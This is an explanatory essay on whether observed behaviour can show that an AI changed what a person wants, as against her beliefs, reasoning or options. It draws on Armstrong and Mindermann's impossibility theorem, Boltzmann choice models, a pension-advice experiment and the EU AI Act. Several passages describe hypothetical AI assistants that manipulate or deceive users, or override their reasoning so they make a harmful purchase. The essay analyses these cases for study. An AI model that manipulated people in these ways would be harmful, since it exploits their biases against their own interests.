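# Did the AI Change What People Want or Only What They Do? The Unidentifiability of Values and Rationality

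## What is being measured when an AI is said to influence a person?

When people say that an AI system influenced someone, they usually mean that the person did something different because of it. That difference could come from a change in what the person wants, what they believe, or how they reasoned. Economists infer preferences from choices, a method called revealed preference, and recommender systems estimate a user's tastes from clicks and listening history. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that recommendations also change the behaviour that the system then uses to estimate those tastes.

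Suppose a person with some savings is choosing between two funds. One pays a small, steady return. The other is volatile and may pay a large return or lose money. She leans towards the steady fund, but after spending twenty minutes asking an AI assistant about inflation and retirement, she puts her money into the volatile one. At least four descriptions of what happened fit these facts.

- She now values the prize more. Talk of an early retirement made a large gain matter to her in a way it had not before.
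- She wants what she always wanted, but she now thinks the volatile fund likelier to do well. The assistant may have told her something true about its record, or something false.
- Her aims and her view of the funds stayed put, and her reasoning changed. Perhaps she had avoided volatile funds out of habit and compared the two properly for once. Or perhaps the assistant hurried her and she stopped comparing.
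- She faces different options. The assistant offered to fill in the forms for the volatile fund and for no other, say, or it got her access to a fund that had been closed to her.

Several of these can be true at once. The one about reasoning covers two cases that call for opposite judgments, since a person can end up making the same purchase by reasoning more carefully or less carefully.

### Wants, reasoning and beliefs

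A few formal terms distinguish these descriptions. Most come from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017).

A *policy* is a full description of what a person would do in every situation. The saver's policy covers what she chooses today and what she would choose if the prize were half as large or if the steady fund closed. A situation can include its history, so "after talking to the assistant" and "without having talked to it" are two different situations, and the same policy covers both. An observer only ever sees a few of the choices a policy describes.

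A *reward function* formally represents what a person wants by assigning a number to each combination of situation and action, with higher numbers for those the person prefers. If she cares a great deal about never losing her deposit, her reward function assigns very low numbers to losing it.

The *planner* is the function that turns a reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann put all of a person's rationality and biases into it. For a saver, that includes her arithmetic, her patience, her habit of looking only at last year's returns, and her panic when markets fall. Savers with the same reward function can buy different funds because their planners differ, and savers who want quite different things can buy the same fund, so the purchase alone doesn't show what a saver wants. A *decomposition* of an observed policy is a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

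A *belief* is what the person takes to be true or likely, such as the chance that the volatile fund pays its prize. This scheme has no separate place for beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann mention false beliefs alongside forgetfulness and limited planning as products of limited cognitive capacity, which makes them part of the planner. Models of gambling tend to treat beliefs separately. *Evolution of value-based decision-making preferences in the population* (2017), for instance, computes the value of a gamble as the utility of the outcome multiplied by the probability that the person assigns to it. The separation is useful here because, for a saver, wanting the prize more is very different from thinking it more likely.

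Options are part of the world rather than the person. If the assistant made a new fund available, her situation changed, but her wants and her planner need not have changed. If the fund already existed and she had not heard of it, her beliefs changed. Franklin and colleagues use the term *choice architecture* for the physical and social environment in which people act, and they treat it as a cause of both behaviour and preferences.

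*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the machine-learning term for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. An assistant would be doing a crude version of this if it watched the saver buy the volatile fund and concluded that she likes risk. Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from advertising, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product, and concludes that they really like it.

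### Boltzmann rationality

Working back from a choice to a want requires an assumption about the planner. The planner that an analyst assumes for this purpose is a *behavioural model*. The simplest one has people always take the best option, which makes every mistake look like a desire. The usual repair is *Boltzmann rationality*, also called noisy rationality: better actions are chosen with exponentially higher probability. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, call it the standard model of human decision-making. For two options it comes to one line:

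log( P(volatile) / P(steady) ) = β × ( V(volatile) − V(steady) )

The left side is the log-odds of choosing the volatile fund, which is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the person is to choose it than the other fund. On the right, V is the value she places on each fund, and β measures how reliably she picks the one she values more. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes the two extremes. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she approaches perfect rationality. In between she makes mistakes, more often when the funds differ little in value to her than when they differ a lot. With β at 1 and a value difference of one unit, she picks the better fund about 73% of the time. Doubling β raises that to about 88%, and doubling the value difference instead has the same effect because the formula depends only on the product of the two.

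If the value of the volatile fund is the worth of the prize to the saver multiplied by the probability she assigns to getting it, the equation can represent most of the explanations for her behavior. Her wants determine the worth of the prize, her beliefs determine the probability, and β roughly represents how carefully she reasons. The options available to her determine which funds appear in the equation. An analyst who sees only that she became more likely to buy the volatile fund knows that the left-hand side changed and has to decide which term on the right changed.

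Reading β as care has a formal basis. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) cites a derivation in which a person starts out indifferent between actions and can use a limited amount of energy to find out which are better. Boltzmann choice is then the person's best strategy, and β represents the amount of energy. The paper also notes that the model is widely used to explain how people bet, which is similar to what the saver is doing.

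This remains an assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to an alternative, the random-utility models common in marketing research, in which people always choose the option with the highest utility, but those utilities vary from one occasion to the next. A more serious limitation is that a low β makes a person's choices more random but cannot make her favour the worse fund. Real biases push choices in a particular direction. Someone who gives too much weight to the first number she hears will err towards that number every time, and a model that allows only for noise will tend to treat the error as a preference. Horter and colleagues raise this problem with the training of language models on human comparisons, where developers typically use the same β for every annotator and every question. In their method, β varies with how likely each judgement is to reflect a cognitive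 bias.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without one, any reward function is compatible with the behaviour.

### What random assignment can establish

The *behavioural effect* of an AI is the difference between what people do with its influence and what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same saver, but with a large group, a researcher can choose at random who talks to the assistant. The two groups are then alike on average in everything else, including their wants, beliefs and skill with money, so the difference in the share who buy the volatile fund estimates the average behavioural effect. The great strength of this estimate is that it requires no theory of how people decide. But because it is an average, it would show no effect if the assistant pushed as many savers towards the volatile fund as away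 from it.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, ran an experiment close to the savings case. They asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on the resulting portfolio's simulated performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and could revise their own. The final portfolios of the two groups differed by about 37% of the distance between the two recommendations, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 43%. Because participants were randomly assigned to a recommendation, this difference can be attributed to the advice. Choi, Kim and colleagues limit the claim to these two portfolios and do not rank the two GPT models that produced them. The study had no group without AI advice, so it measures the effect of receiving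 one recommendation rather than the other.

In economics, *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009) uses a *persuasion rate*, which is the difference in behaviour between the two groups, divided by the difference in the share who received the message, and divided again by the share of people who would not have acted without it. In the paper's illustration, a mailing raises turnout by one percentage point, but it reached only 10% of the people it was meant for, and 80% would have voted regardless. The persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%, which is a much better guide to the mailing's power than the one-point rise. But the rate is calculated only from who received the message and who acted, so 50% is compatible with the mailing having told people the date of the election or having given them a new sense of duty.

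The pension experiment shows how hard it is to explain the AI's effect. Afterwards, 27% of participants thought that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's. By the researchers' calculation, this was true of 3%. The participants who thought so revised their portfolios as much as the others did, but directed less of the revision towards the recommendation. Choi and colleagues call this link descriptive rather than causal, because they had not assigned the beliefs at random and asked about them only after the decision, when a participant might have been justifying a choice already made. They did randomise whether a short rationale came with the recommendation, and found no reliable difference in how far participants followed it. The recommendation could still have changed beliefs without a rationale, since a saver can take it as a sign that a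 fund is good.

### Why it matters which description is right

Neither of the two portfolios was simply better than the other. The aggressive recommendation offered an expected return 3.12 percentage points higher and volatility 6.26 points higher. Participants who saw it ended up with more return and more risk, and the researchers detected no difference in the Sharpe ratio, which measures return above a safe asset per unit of risk. The behavioural effect therefore doesn't show whether the advice left people better off. That depends on how much risk each of them wants to bear, which is a question about their reward functions.

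DellaVigna and Gentzkow divide theories of persuasion into belief-based theories, in which a message changes what people think is true, and preference-based theories, in which it works independently of beliefs. In a simple model where people handle information rationally, the existence of persuasive messages cannot leave them worse off, but there is no such guarantee when persuasion works through emotion or a change of preference. They acknowledge that their second category is broad, since it includes both advertising that directly affects what people enjoy and superficial cues that sway a decision without informing it. In the saver's case, the first would change her reward function and the second would affect her planner.

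Judging influence ethically requires finer distinctions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines rational persuasion as influence that offers facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. Deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, is a type of manipulation. Nudging changes how a choice is set up, while coercion forcibly restricts it. An assistant could bring about the same purchase in any of these ways.

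These categories don't correspond exactly to the formal ones. True and false statements about a fund both influence the saver through her beliefs, so proof that a belief changed would not show whether the assistant had informed or deceived her. Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish the harm in the process, which manipulation always involves, from the harm in the outcome, which depends on whether the change goes against the person's own interest. Researchers can study the process partly through the assistant's messages, but to judge whether the outcome was harmful, someone has to say what the saver's interest is.

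Changing a person's aims is not always wrong, either. Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation, giving weight to what people want their own preferences to be and how they want them to form. A saver who had asked for help in becoming less timid about money might welcome a change that another would resent. They also argue that behaviour often precedes and produces preferences. If so, a saver who bought the volatile fund by mistake could come to like risk through holding it, and an initial effect on her planner would then lead to a change in her reward function.

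The same distinctions matter in law. The EU AI Act's *Chapter II* bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the person must also take a decision that they "would not have otherwise taken", and significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, from the preamble to the act, includes serious damage to financial interests among such harms, so the ban could cover a savings assistant. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that the distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion". A randomised trial is well suited to showing that savers would otherwise have decided differently. But the claim that the assistant impaired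 their ability to decide is about their beliefs and planners, and a regulator could not establish it from the two groups' purchase records alone.

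## Why can behaviour not reveal both what people want and how well they reason?

Purchase records are limited evidence, but even complete data on the saver's behaviour would not show a regulator what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for an observer who knows her complete policy and exactly how the world responds to each of her actions. Watching her for longer would add nothing, because this observer can already predict everything she does.

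Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the same predicament in a 2015 post. He called it the *easy goal inference problem* because it assumes unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and he thought the general case remained wide open. An accurate model of the saver is enough for a system that only has to imitate her, but a system that should make better decisions than she does also has to know which of her decisions were mistakes. A model could predict every one of her panic sales without indicating whether she was wrong to sell.

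### Any wants can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe the person's world as a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy if together they produce it. Their Theorem 1 has two halves:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
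- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first half, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. The second half is true by definition, since a planner can produce a policy only if there is some reward function for which it does so. The saver's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. It rules out only the planners that could not produce that behaviour under any reward function.

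A planner that ignores its reward function is psychologically implausible, but many other explanations fit the same behaviour. In a simple example, the saver's employer pays into the volatile fund on her behalf each month, and she either holds the new units or sells them. The market is either calm or falling. Her entire policy is to hold when it is calm and sell when it is falling. Her choices don't affect the market, so the best action in each state is the one with the higher reward. The table gives five decompositions of this policy.

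| Decomposition | Reward when calm (hold / sell) | Reward when falling (hold / sell) | Planner | When she makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and panic | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Takes the best action when calm, the worst when falling | In falling markets |
| Indifferent planner | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Holds when calm and sells when falling, whatever the rewards | Never |
| Greedy planner | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Never |
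| Anti-greedy planner | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Always |
| Sign-flipped twin of growth and panic | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Takes the worst action when calm, the best when falling | In calm markets |

A financial adviser would probably choose the growth-and-panic explanation, in which the investor wants her savings to grow but loses her nerve when prices drop. Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy decompositions *degenerate*. An observer can construct all three for any policy without knowing anything about the person. The indifferent planner has the policy built into it, so the explanation doesn't require her to want anything. The greedy planner is paired with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, so everything she does is what she wanted. The anti-greedy planner is paired with the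 negative of that reward function, so she gets everything wrong.

Every decomposition, even a sensible one, has a sign-flipped twin. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define its negative, −p, as the planner that treats each reward function the way p treats the opposite one, so −p(R) = p(−R). When −p is applied to the reward function −R, the two minus signs cancel and the result is p(R), the original policy. In the saver's case, the twin describes someone who wants to be out of the market but only manages to act on it when prices fall.

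The last column shows that her policy would be the same whether she was making mistakes in both states, in neither, or in only one. An assistant that accepted the growth-and-panic explanation would try to talk her out of selling in a crash, while one that accepted its twin would try to talk her out of holding the rest of the time.

### How much an assistant could lose

The damage can be measured as regret, which is the best possible score minus the score achieved. Suppose an assistant takes over the saver's choices for ten months without knowing whether she wants to hold or to sell. Each month scores 1 if the assistant does what she wants and 0 if it doesn't, so the best possible score is 10. If the assistant holds for *k* months and sells for the rest, its regret is 10 − *k* if she wants to hold and *k* if she wants to sell. These two regrets always add up to 10, so at least one of them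 is 5 or more. The safest course is to hold for five months and sell for five, but even that can still lose half of the possible score.

The general result comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They studied AI agents that learn from a reward signal that may be wrong, such as a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and registers the maximum. If the signal can be wrong in any way at all, then for every possible true reward function there is an opposite one that would have produced the same signal. The ten-month sum then works for any policy π that the agent might follow:

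max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

For some reward function, the agent's regret is at least half of the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to people by treating behaviour as the faulty signal. The saver's planner distorts her wants when it turns them into actions, and the observer knows of no limit on that distortion.

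This worst-case bound depends on allowing every reward function and every distortion. Everitt and colleagues themselves call it unsurprising, because under those conditions the signal has effectively no connection with the truth. So the bound gives no estimate of how wrong an ordinary assistant with ordinary assumptions would be. One reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference the paper was submitted to, saw little novelty in this part and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise their simplicity argument more.

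### Why more situations do not help

Researchers in IRL already knew that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and they had partial remedies. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two sources of this problem. *Representational* unidentifiability arises because the same preferences can be written on different scales. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, much as prices in cents lead to the same choices as prices in dollars. *Experimental* unidentifiability arises when the person has not yet faced a situation in which two reward functions that differ in more than scale would lead to different choices. An experimenter who can freely set how actions lead to outcomes can remove this second kind, using a small number of environments to recover the reward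 function up to its scale.

One exception is a constant reward function, which no series of experiments can rule out because a person who gets the same reward from everything could behave in any way. Amin and Singh therefore require their method to be correct only for people whose rewards are not constant. The indifferent planner's zero reward is constant, so they had already excluded it by definition in this older work.

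The remedy also works for people who choose imperfectly, provided that the analyst knows in what way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume a form of Boltzmann choice that looks ahead to future rewards, with a known degree of randomness λ, which corresponds to 1/β. They show that the reward functions compatible with a policy are exactly those of the form

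R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, and γ is the weight she gives to the next period relative to this one. The function v gives the total value she can expect from each state onward, including a small bonus the model adds for randomness. The policy π gives no information about v, so the analyst can choose any value of v for each state. In the saver's two states, the analyst has four rewards to find. Her behaviour supplies two independent probabilities, one for each state, so two numbers remain open. But if the analyst also sees how she behaves with a different γ, or in a sufficiently different environment, the rewards can be determined up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise requires at least two experts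 who maximise the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or one expert who adapts as the environment changes while the reward stays fixed.

Each of these results assumes the planner is known. If it is unknown, a new environment gives the observer more behaviour to explain but also more ways to explain it. Adding ten more kinds of market would lengthen the saver's policy, but Theorem 1 would still apply. Armstrong and Mindermann already give the observer the whole policy, so in their setting there is no more behaviour to collect.

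### Why simpler explanations are no answer

When theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, and it seems reasonable to do the same here. The indifferent planner seems contrived because it contains a full list of what the saver does, while "she wants growth but panics" seems much shorter.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A program for the simplest decomposition compatible with a person's policy can be extended in two steps. The first applies the planner to the reward function, which yields the policy. The second turns this policy into the planner that always produces it, paired with a reward of zero. The result is a program for the indifferent decomposition that is only a few instructions longer than the original. Even if "she wants growth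 but panics" is the shortest way to generate her behaviour, the program for the indifferent decomposition can generate it that way too.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the adviser's explanation is the single symbol 0 and every other explanation is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a *reasonable* language, one that can briefly express a few basic operations: applying a planner to a reward function, reversing the sign of both, and turning a policy into an indifferent planner or into a reward for following it. More exactly, a language is c-reasonable if converting any decomposition into a degenerate one, or into its sign-flipped version, adds at most c to its complexity. They leave how small c must be to intuition. Under this condition, they prove two propositions.

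- Proposition 7: the three degenerate decompositions are within c of the lowest complexity of any decomposition compatible with the policy.
- Proposition 8: any compatible decomposition and its sign-flipped twin differ in complexity by at most c.

An obvious fix is to measure complexity by running time as well as program length. This doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, because it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Nor does it rule out the other two degenerate decompositions if the planner can read the program that computes the rewards, although Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof. Another fix is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes all three, but a mixture of them can still meet the requirement, for instance one that uses the indifferent planner for some states and the greedy planner for others.

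The larger the constant c is, the weaker the propositions are. In the usual way of turning complexity into probability, each additional bit of program halves an explanation's weight, so a conversion that adds ten bits makes a degenerate decomposition about a thousand times less probable than the one it came from. The reviewer who found the regret result unoriginal also objected that c could be large in the submitted version, making the result weak, and asked for an upper limit on it. This is less of a problem for the sign-flipped decomposition, because changing a single comparison turns a program that searches for the largest reward into one of the same length that searches for the smallest.

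### What remains a conjecture

Neither proposition shows that the degenerate decompositions are simpler than the one people would endorse. To show that, Armstrong and Mindermann need Conjecture 9, which is that a reasonable decomposition, meaning one that fits human judgements about rationality, is not close to the minimum complexity. They can't prove it, partly because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable". Finding one would come close to solving the original problem. They offer three arguments for the conjecture.

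A reasonable decomposition of behaviour into wants and reasoning would have to be very detailed. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. The decomposition would have to specify how strong this bias is in every situation, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite studies in which participants disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A particular decomposition would therefore contain information about whoever drew it up, as well as about the person's behaviour. Finally, people have thought about human rationality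 for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for working out wants from behaviour.

These arguments show that a reasonable decomposition is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the shortest program that generates the person's behaviour, and that program is complicated too. It may work by computing what the person wants and then applying her habits and biases. If so, the reasonable decomposition would be at or near the minimum complexity, and each degenerate one would have to contain it. The length of the search is weak evidence against this possibility, because nobody has searched through programs in order of length, for people or for physics.

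The best argument on the other side is that a reasonable decomposition fixes both the saver's policy and where she goes wrong, so it must be at least as long as the shortest program that outputs both. If no simple program can compute her mistakes from her policy, the decomposition must be longer than the policy alone. In the two-state example, her mistakes don't follow from the policy, since all four patterns of error fit it. Whether a real person's mistakes would follow from the shortest program for their behaviour is an open question about how minds work. The submitted version of the paper relied on an explicit assumption of this kind. The same reviewer first called it unjustified, then found the explanation for it convincing and raised the paper's score. A second reviewer objected that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour with no experiments on people. Both reviewers seem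 right, and "conjecture" is the right word for the paper's claim about reasonable decompositions.

One objection is that the argument would also make simplicity useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists divide the world into laws and initial conditions, and someone could build a degenerate version with empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, points out that when two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one a physicist uses. With wants, the choice matters because a helper has to act on them. The growth-and-panic explanation makes the same predictions about the saver as its sign-flipped version, but the two call for opposite advice.

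The saver's policy already includes what she would do under all other conditions, so her alternative decompositions agree about those conditions too. Physics is different. Physicists use laws to work out what would have happened under other conditions, as well as to forecast, and a law that merely lists events would be a poor guide to what would have happened. Proposition 8 does not depend on Conjecture 9, so even if the reasonable decomposition turned out to be the simplest of all, its twin would be almost as simple.

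### Normative assumptions and Hume's gap

Choosing among the decompositions requires a *normative assumption*, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for an assumption about the reward function or the planner that observation cannot supply. For the saver, two such assumptions are enough. If she wants the same thing in calm and falling markets, and she chooses well when the market is calm, then she must prefer holding, and selling in a fall is a mistake. If she still wants the same thing in both markets, but people think most clearly when money is at stake, then she must prefer selling, and holding is the mistake. Boltzmann rationality is also a normative assumption. It gives her roughly the same rewards as the greedy planner does, treating her panic as a preference for selling when prices fall.

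Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Hume argued that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is without a further premise. In their version, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought".

The comparison with Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" fits only in part. A person's wish for her savings to grow is a fact about her, and it doesn't follow that she ought to hold the fund or that anyone ought to help her do so. Inferring what she wants from what she does is a step from one fact to another, and in that respect she is like a scientist's subject whose data fit several theories. The scientist can look for a different kind of data, but no further facts could close Hume's gap. Armstrong and Mindermann accept to a degree that other data could reveal what people want, since an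 appendix about poker suggests that knowing how a player computes a decision may reveal what the player is after.

The analogy is stronger for mistakes. Calling the saver's panic a mistake means she should have decided differently, which requires a standard of good reasoning. A full account of her brain might show that fear overrode a calculation about her retirement, but someone would still have to decide whether the fear interfered with what she wanted or was part of it. Biology does not provide the standard either. Christiano thinks the most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which would not be useful to someone trying to help a saver.

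### How people manage to read one another

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, even though the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and were not learned from observation. They think these assumptions feel simple only because people are so practised in using them, just as social skills feel simple until someone tries to program them.

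The first half of that conclusion is hard to avoid. If behaviour and simplicity leave the saver and her twin equally plausible, and nearly everyone picks the saver, then people are relying on something else as well. Whatever it is may be wrong, since people who share a false assumption would still agree.

The claim that they did not learn it from observation needs qualifying. A child surely learns a great deal from hearing adults say that someone is frightened or is being silly. But speech is also behaviour, and to take a remark as a sincere report, the child must already assume something about the speaker's wants and competence. People also know some of their own wants by introspection, and may suppose that others are like them. That would explain much of the agreement, but other people's behaviour can't establish that the supposition is true. So people may learn most of what they know about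 each other, provided they start with some assumptions.

People's agreement on these judgements must also be incomplete, because Armstrong and Mindermann cite disagreements about them in support of Conjecture 9. Almost anyone would agree that a saver who typed an extra zero into an order did not want to buy ten times as much. But two experienced advisers could disagree about whether she is wrong to sell in a falling market. Christiano draws a similar line for machines. Inferring goals works in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple account of their errors is about right, but he doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

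## If an AI changes what a person does, can the data show whether it changed what they want?

The data can show that an AI changed something about a person or her situation, but showing that it changed what she wants requires further assumptions.

Suppose the volatile fund may pay a prize worth *u* to the saver. She believes it will pay with probability *q*, and the steady fund is worth *s* to her. The Boltzmann formula for her choice then becomes

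log( P(volatile) / P(steady) ) = β × ( q × u − s )

Before she talks to the assistant, β = 1, *q* = 0.5, *u* = 10 and *s* = 4. The volatile fund is worth 5 to her and the steady fund 4, so the log-odds are 1 and she picks the volatile fund 73% of the time. Afterwards she picks it 88% of the time, so the log-odds are 2. Even if both percentages are exact and a randomised trial has shown that the assistant caused the change, each row of the table after the first would still explain it.

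| What the assistant changed | β | q | u | s | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| How reliably she chooses | 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| What she believes | 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| How much she wants the prize | 1 | 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Her options (the steady fund now charges a fee) | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Two things: she wants the prize less and thinks it much likelier | 1 | 0.75 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

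Raising the believed chance by a fifth leads to the same purchases as raising the worth of the prize by a fifth, because the formula contains only their product. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's terms, the first change is belief-based persuasion and the second is preference-based. In the last row, the prize matters less to the saver, yet she buys the volatile fund more often. So the 15-point rise doesn't even show whether she wants the prize more or less than before.

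An analyst could use her choices under other conditions to tell some of the rows apart, given enough assumptions about what stayed constant. The formula also ignores time. If the prize were delayed, a wrong guess about how much she discounts the future would add another source of error.

Economists have run into the problem of confusing wants with beliefs in the ultimatum game, where a proposer offers to divide a sum of money and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence of a preference for fairness. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) considers six types of proposer. Each type either cares only about his own payoff or strongly prefers fairness, and holds one of three beliefs about which offers the responder will accept. Four of the six types would offer half.

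An AI adviser could move a proposer between these types. In Manski's calculation, a selfish proposer who thinks that even an offer of nothing has a 50% chance of acceptance will offer a quarter of the money. He will offer half if an adviser either persuades him that the chance starts at zero and rises with the offer, or leaves his beliefs alone and makes him care about fairness.

It is just as hard to separate wants from reliability. Consumer choice researchers use logit models, which have the same form as the Boltzmann formula, and many have tried to estimate how people differ in *scale*. Scale is how strongly the factors in the model influence choices relative to the factors left out. For the saver, β plays this role. In *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, Hess and Train (2017) compare several such models and find that none separates differences in scale from other patterns in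 what people care about, though many published papers wrongly claim to have done so.

Their account also gives a reason to doubt that β measures how carefully a person chooses. Choices look random to a researcher when they depend on things the researcher has left out. Suppose the saver pays attention to which companies each fund invests in, but the model omits this. A conversation that made her care less about those companies would then look like an improvement in her reasoning.

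### What a change in behaviour can refute

Theorem 1 concerns a single policy. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), another version of the same paper, discusses an AI's influence on people in an appendix. It does not state the theorem for a change from one policy to another, but the extension is short.

The saver follows policy π₀ without the AI's influence and policy π₁ with it. By Theorem 1, for any two reward functions R₀ and R₁, some planner turns R₀ into π₀ and some planner turns R₁ into π₁. The two reward functions can be related in any way. They could be equal, which would mean the AI changed only her planner, or opposites, which would mean it reversed everything she wants. As long as the planner can change too, both policies fit any account of what happened to her values, including that they didn't change.

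The other half of the theorem gives a similar result for planners. Suppose an analyst holds the planner fixed, and that planner can produce both policies. Then some pair of reward functions explains the difference, and the analyst will attribute the whole behavioural effect to a change in what the person wants. An analyst who holds the reward function fixed will attribute the same effect entirely to the planner.

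A planner is a function, so the same planner applied to the same reward function always gives the same policy. If beliefs and options are listed separately, a change in a person's behaviour means that at least one of her wants, planner, beliefs or options has changed, but it doesn't show which. A randomised trial can also show that the AI caused the change, at least for some participants. To conclude that the AI changed what savers want, one would still have to rule out the other explanations, for instance by establishing that their planners, beliefs and options stayed the same.

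A planner that exactly compensates for reversed wants seems contrived. An analyst could reasonably exclude the most extreme accounts by assuming that a twenty-minute conversation doesn't alter a person's reasoning that much. But this assumption wouldn't exclude any row in the table, because each requires only an ordinary change in the saver or her options.

Unchanged behaviour doesn't prove unchanged values either. Suppose the assistant makes the saver care less about the prize, so that *u* falls to 8, but also raises her estimate of its probability to 0.625. The volatile fund is still worth 5 to her, and she still picks it 73% of the time. Or suppose the prize comes to be worth 12 to her, while the rush of the conversation halves her reliability. The log-odds are 0.5 × (6 − 4), which is 1 again. A trial would find no effect in either case, even though the assistant had changed what she wants.

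A change in what someone wants can leave her behavior the same even when no other change cancels it out. Someone who reliably takes the best option will behave no differently if she comes to want that option even more. If one of Manski's proposers believes that the chance of acceptance rises from zero to certainty as the offer approaches half, he will offer half whether he is selfish or fair. An adviser that converted him from selfishness to fairness would not change his offers.

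### A switch for influence

In their appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann represent influence with one policy instead of two by adding a switch to every state of the world. The switch is 0 if the AI has left the person alone and 1 if it has influenced her. The AI acts only once, at the start, when it either leaves her alone or sets the switch to 1 and chooses a reward function, Rᵃ. The switch then stays fixed and affects only her behaviour. She follows her ordinary policy if it is 0 and the policy that best maximises Rᵃ if it is 1. The model doesn't specify how the influence works, but Armstrong and Mindermann mention manipulative advertisements as a very mild case, and propaganda, drugs and brain surgery as more extreme ones.

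They then consider two planners. The *rational* planner always chooses what is best by the person's reward function. The *overridden* planner does the same while the switch is off, but when the switch is on, it produces the AI's chosen behaviour whatever the person wants. They also consider two reward functions. The *original* one, R, makes her ordinary behaviour rational and does not depend on the switch. The *twisted* one equals R when the switch is off and Rᵃ when it is on.

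If the saver buys the steady fund when left alone and the volatile fund under the AI's influence, the four combinations are as follows.

| Decomposition | Planner | Reward function | What it means for the saver | Fits her behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wants | Rational | Twisted | She reasons well and now wants the volatile fund | Yes |
| Lucky override | Overridden | Twisted | The AI bypassed her reasoning, but the purchase happens to serve her new wants | Yes |
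| Harmful override | Overridden | Original | She still wants the steady fund, and the AI made her buy the other | Yes |
| No change | Rational | Original | She buys the steady fund with or without influence | No |

The data exclude only the combination in which nothing changed, just as in the general argument.

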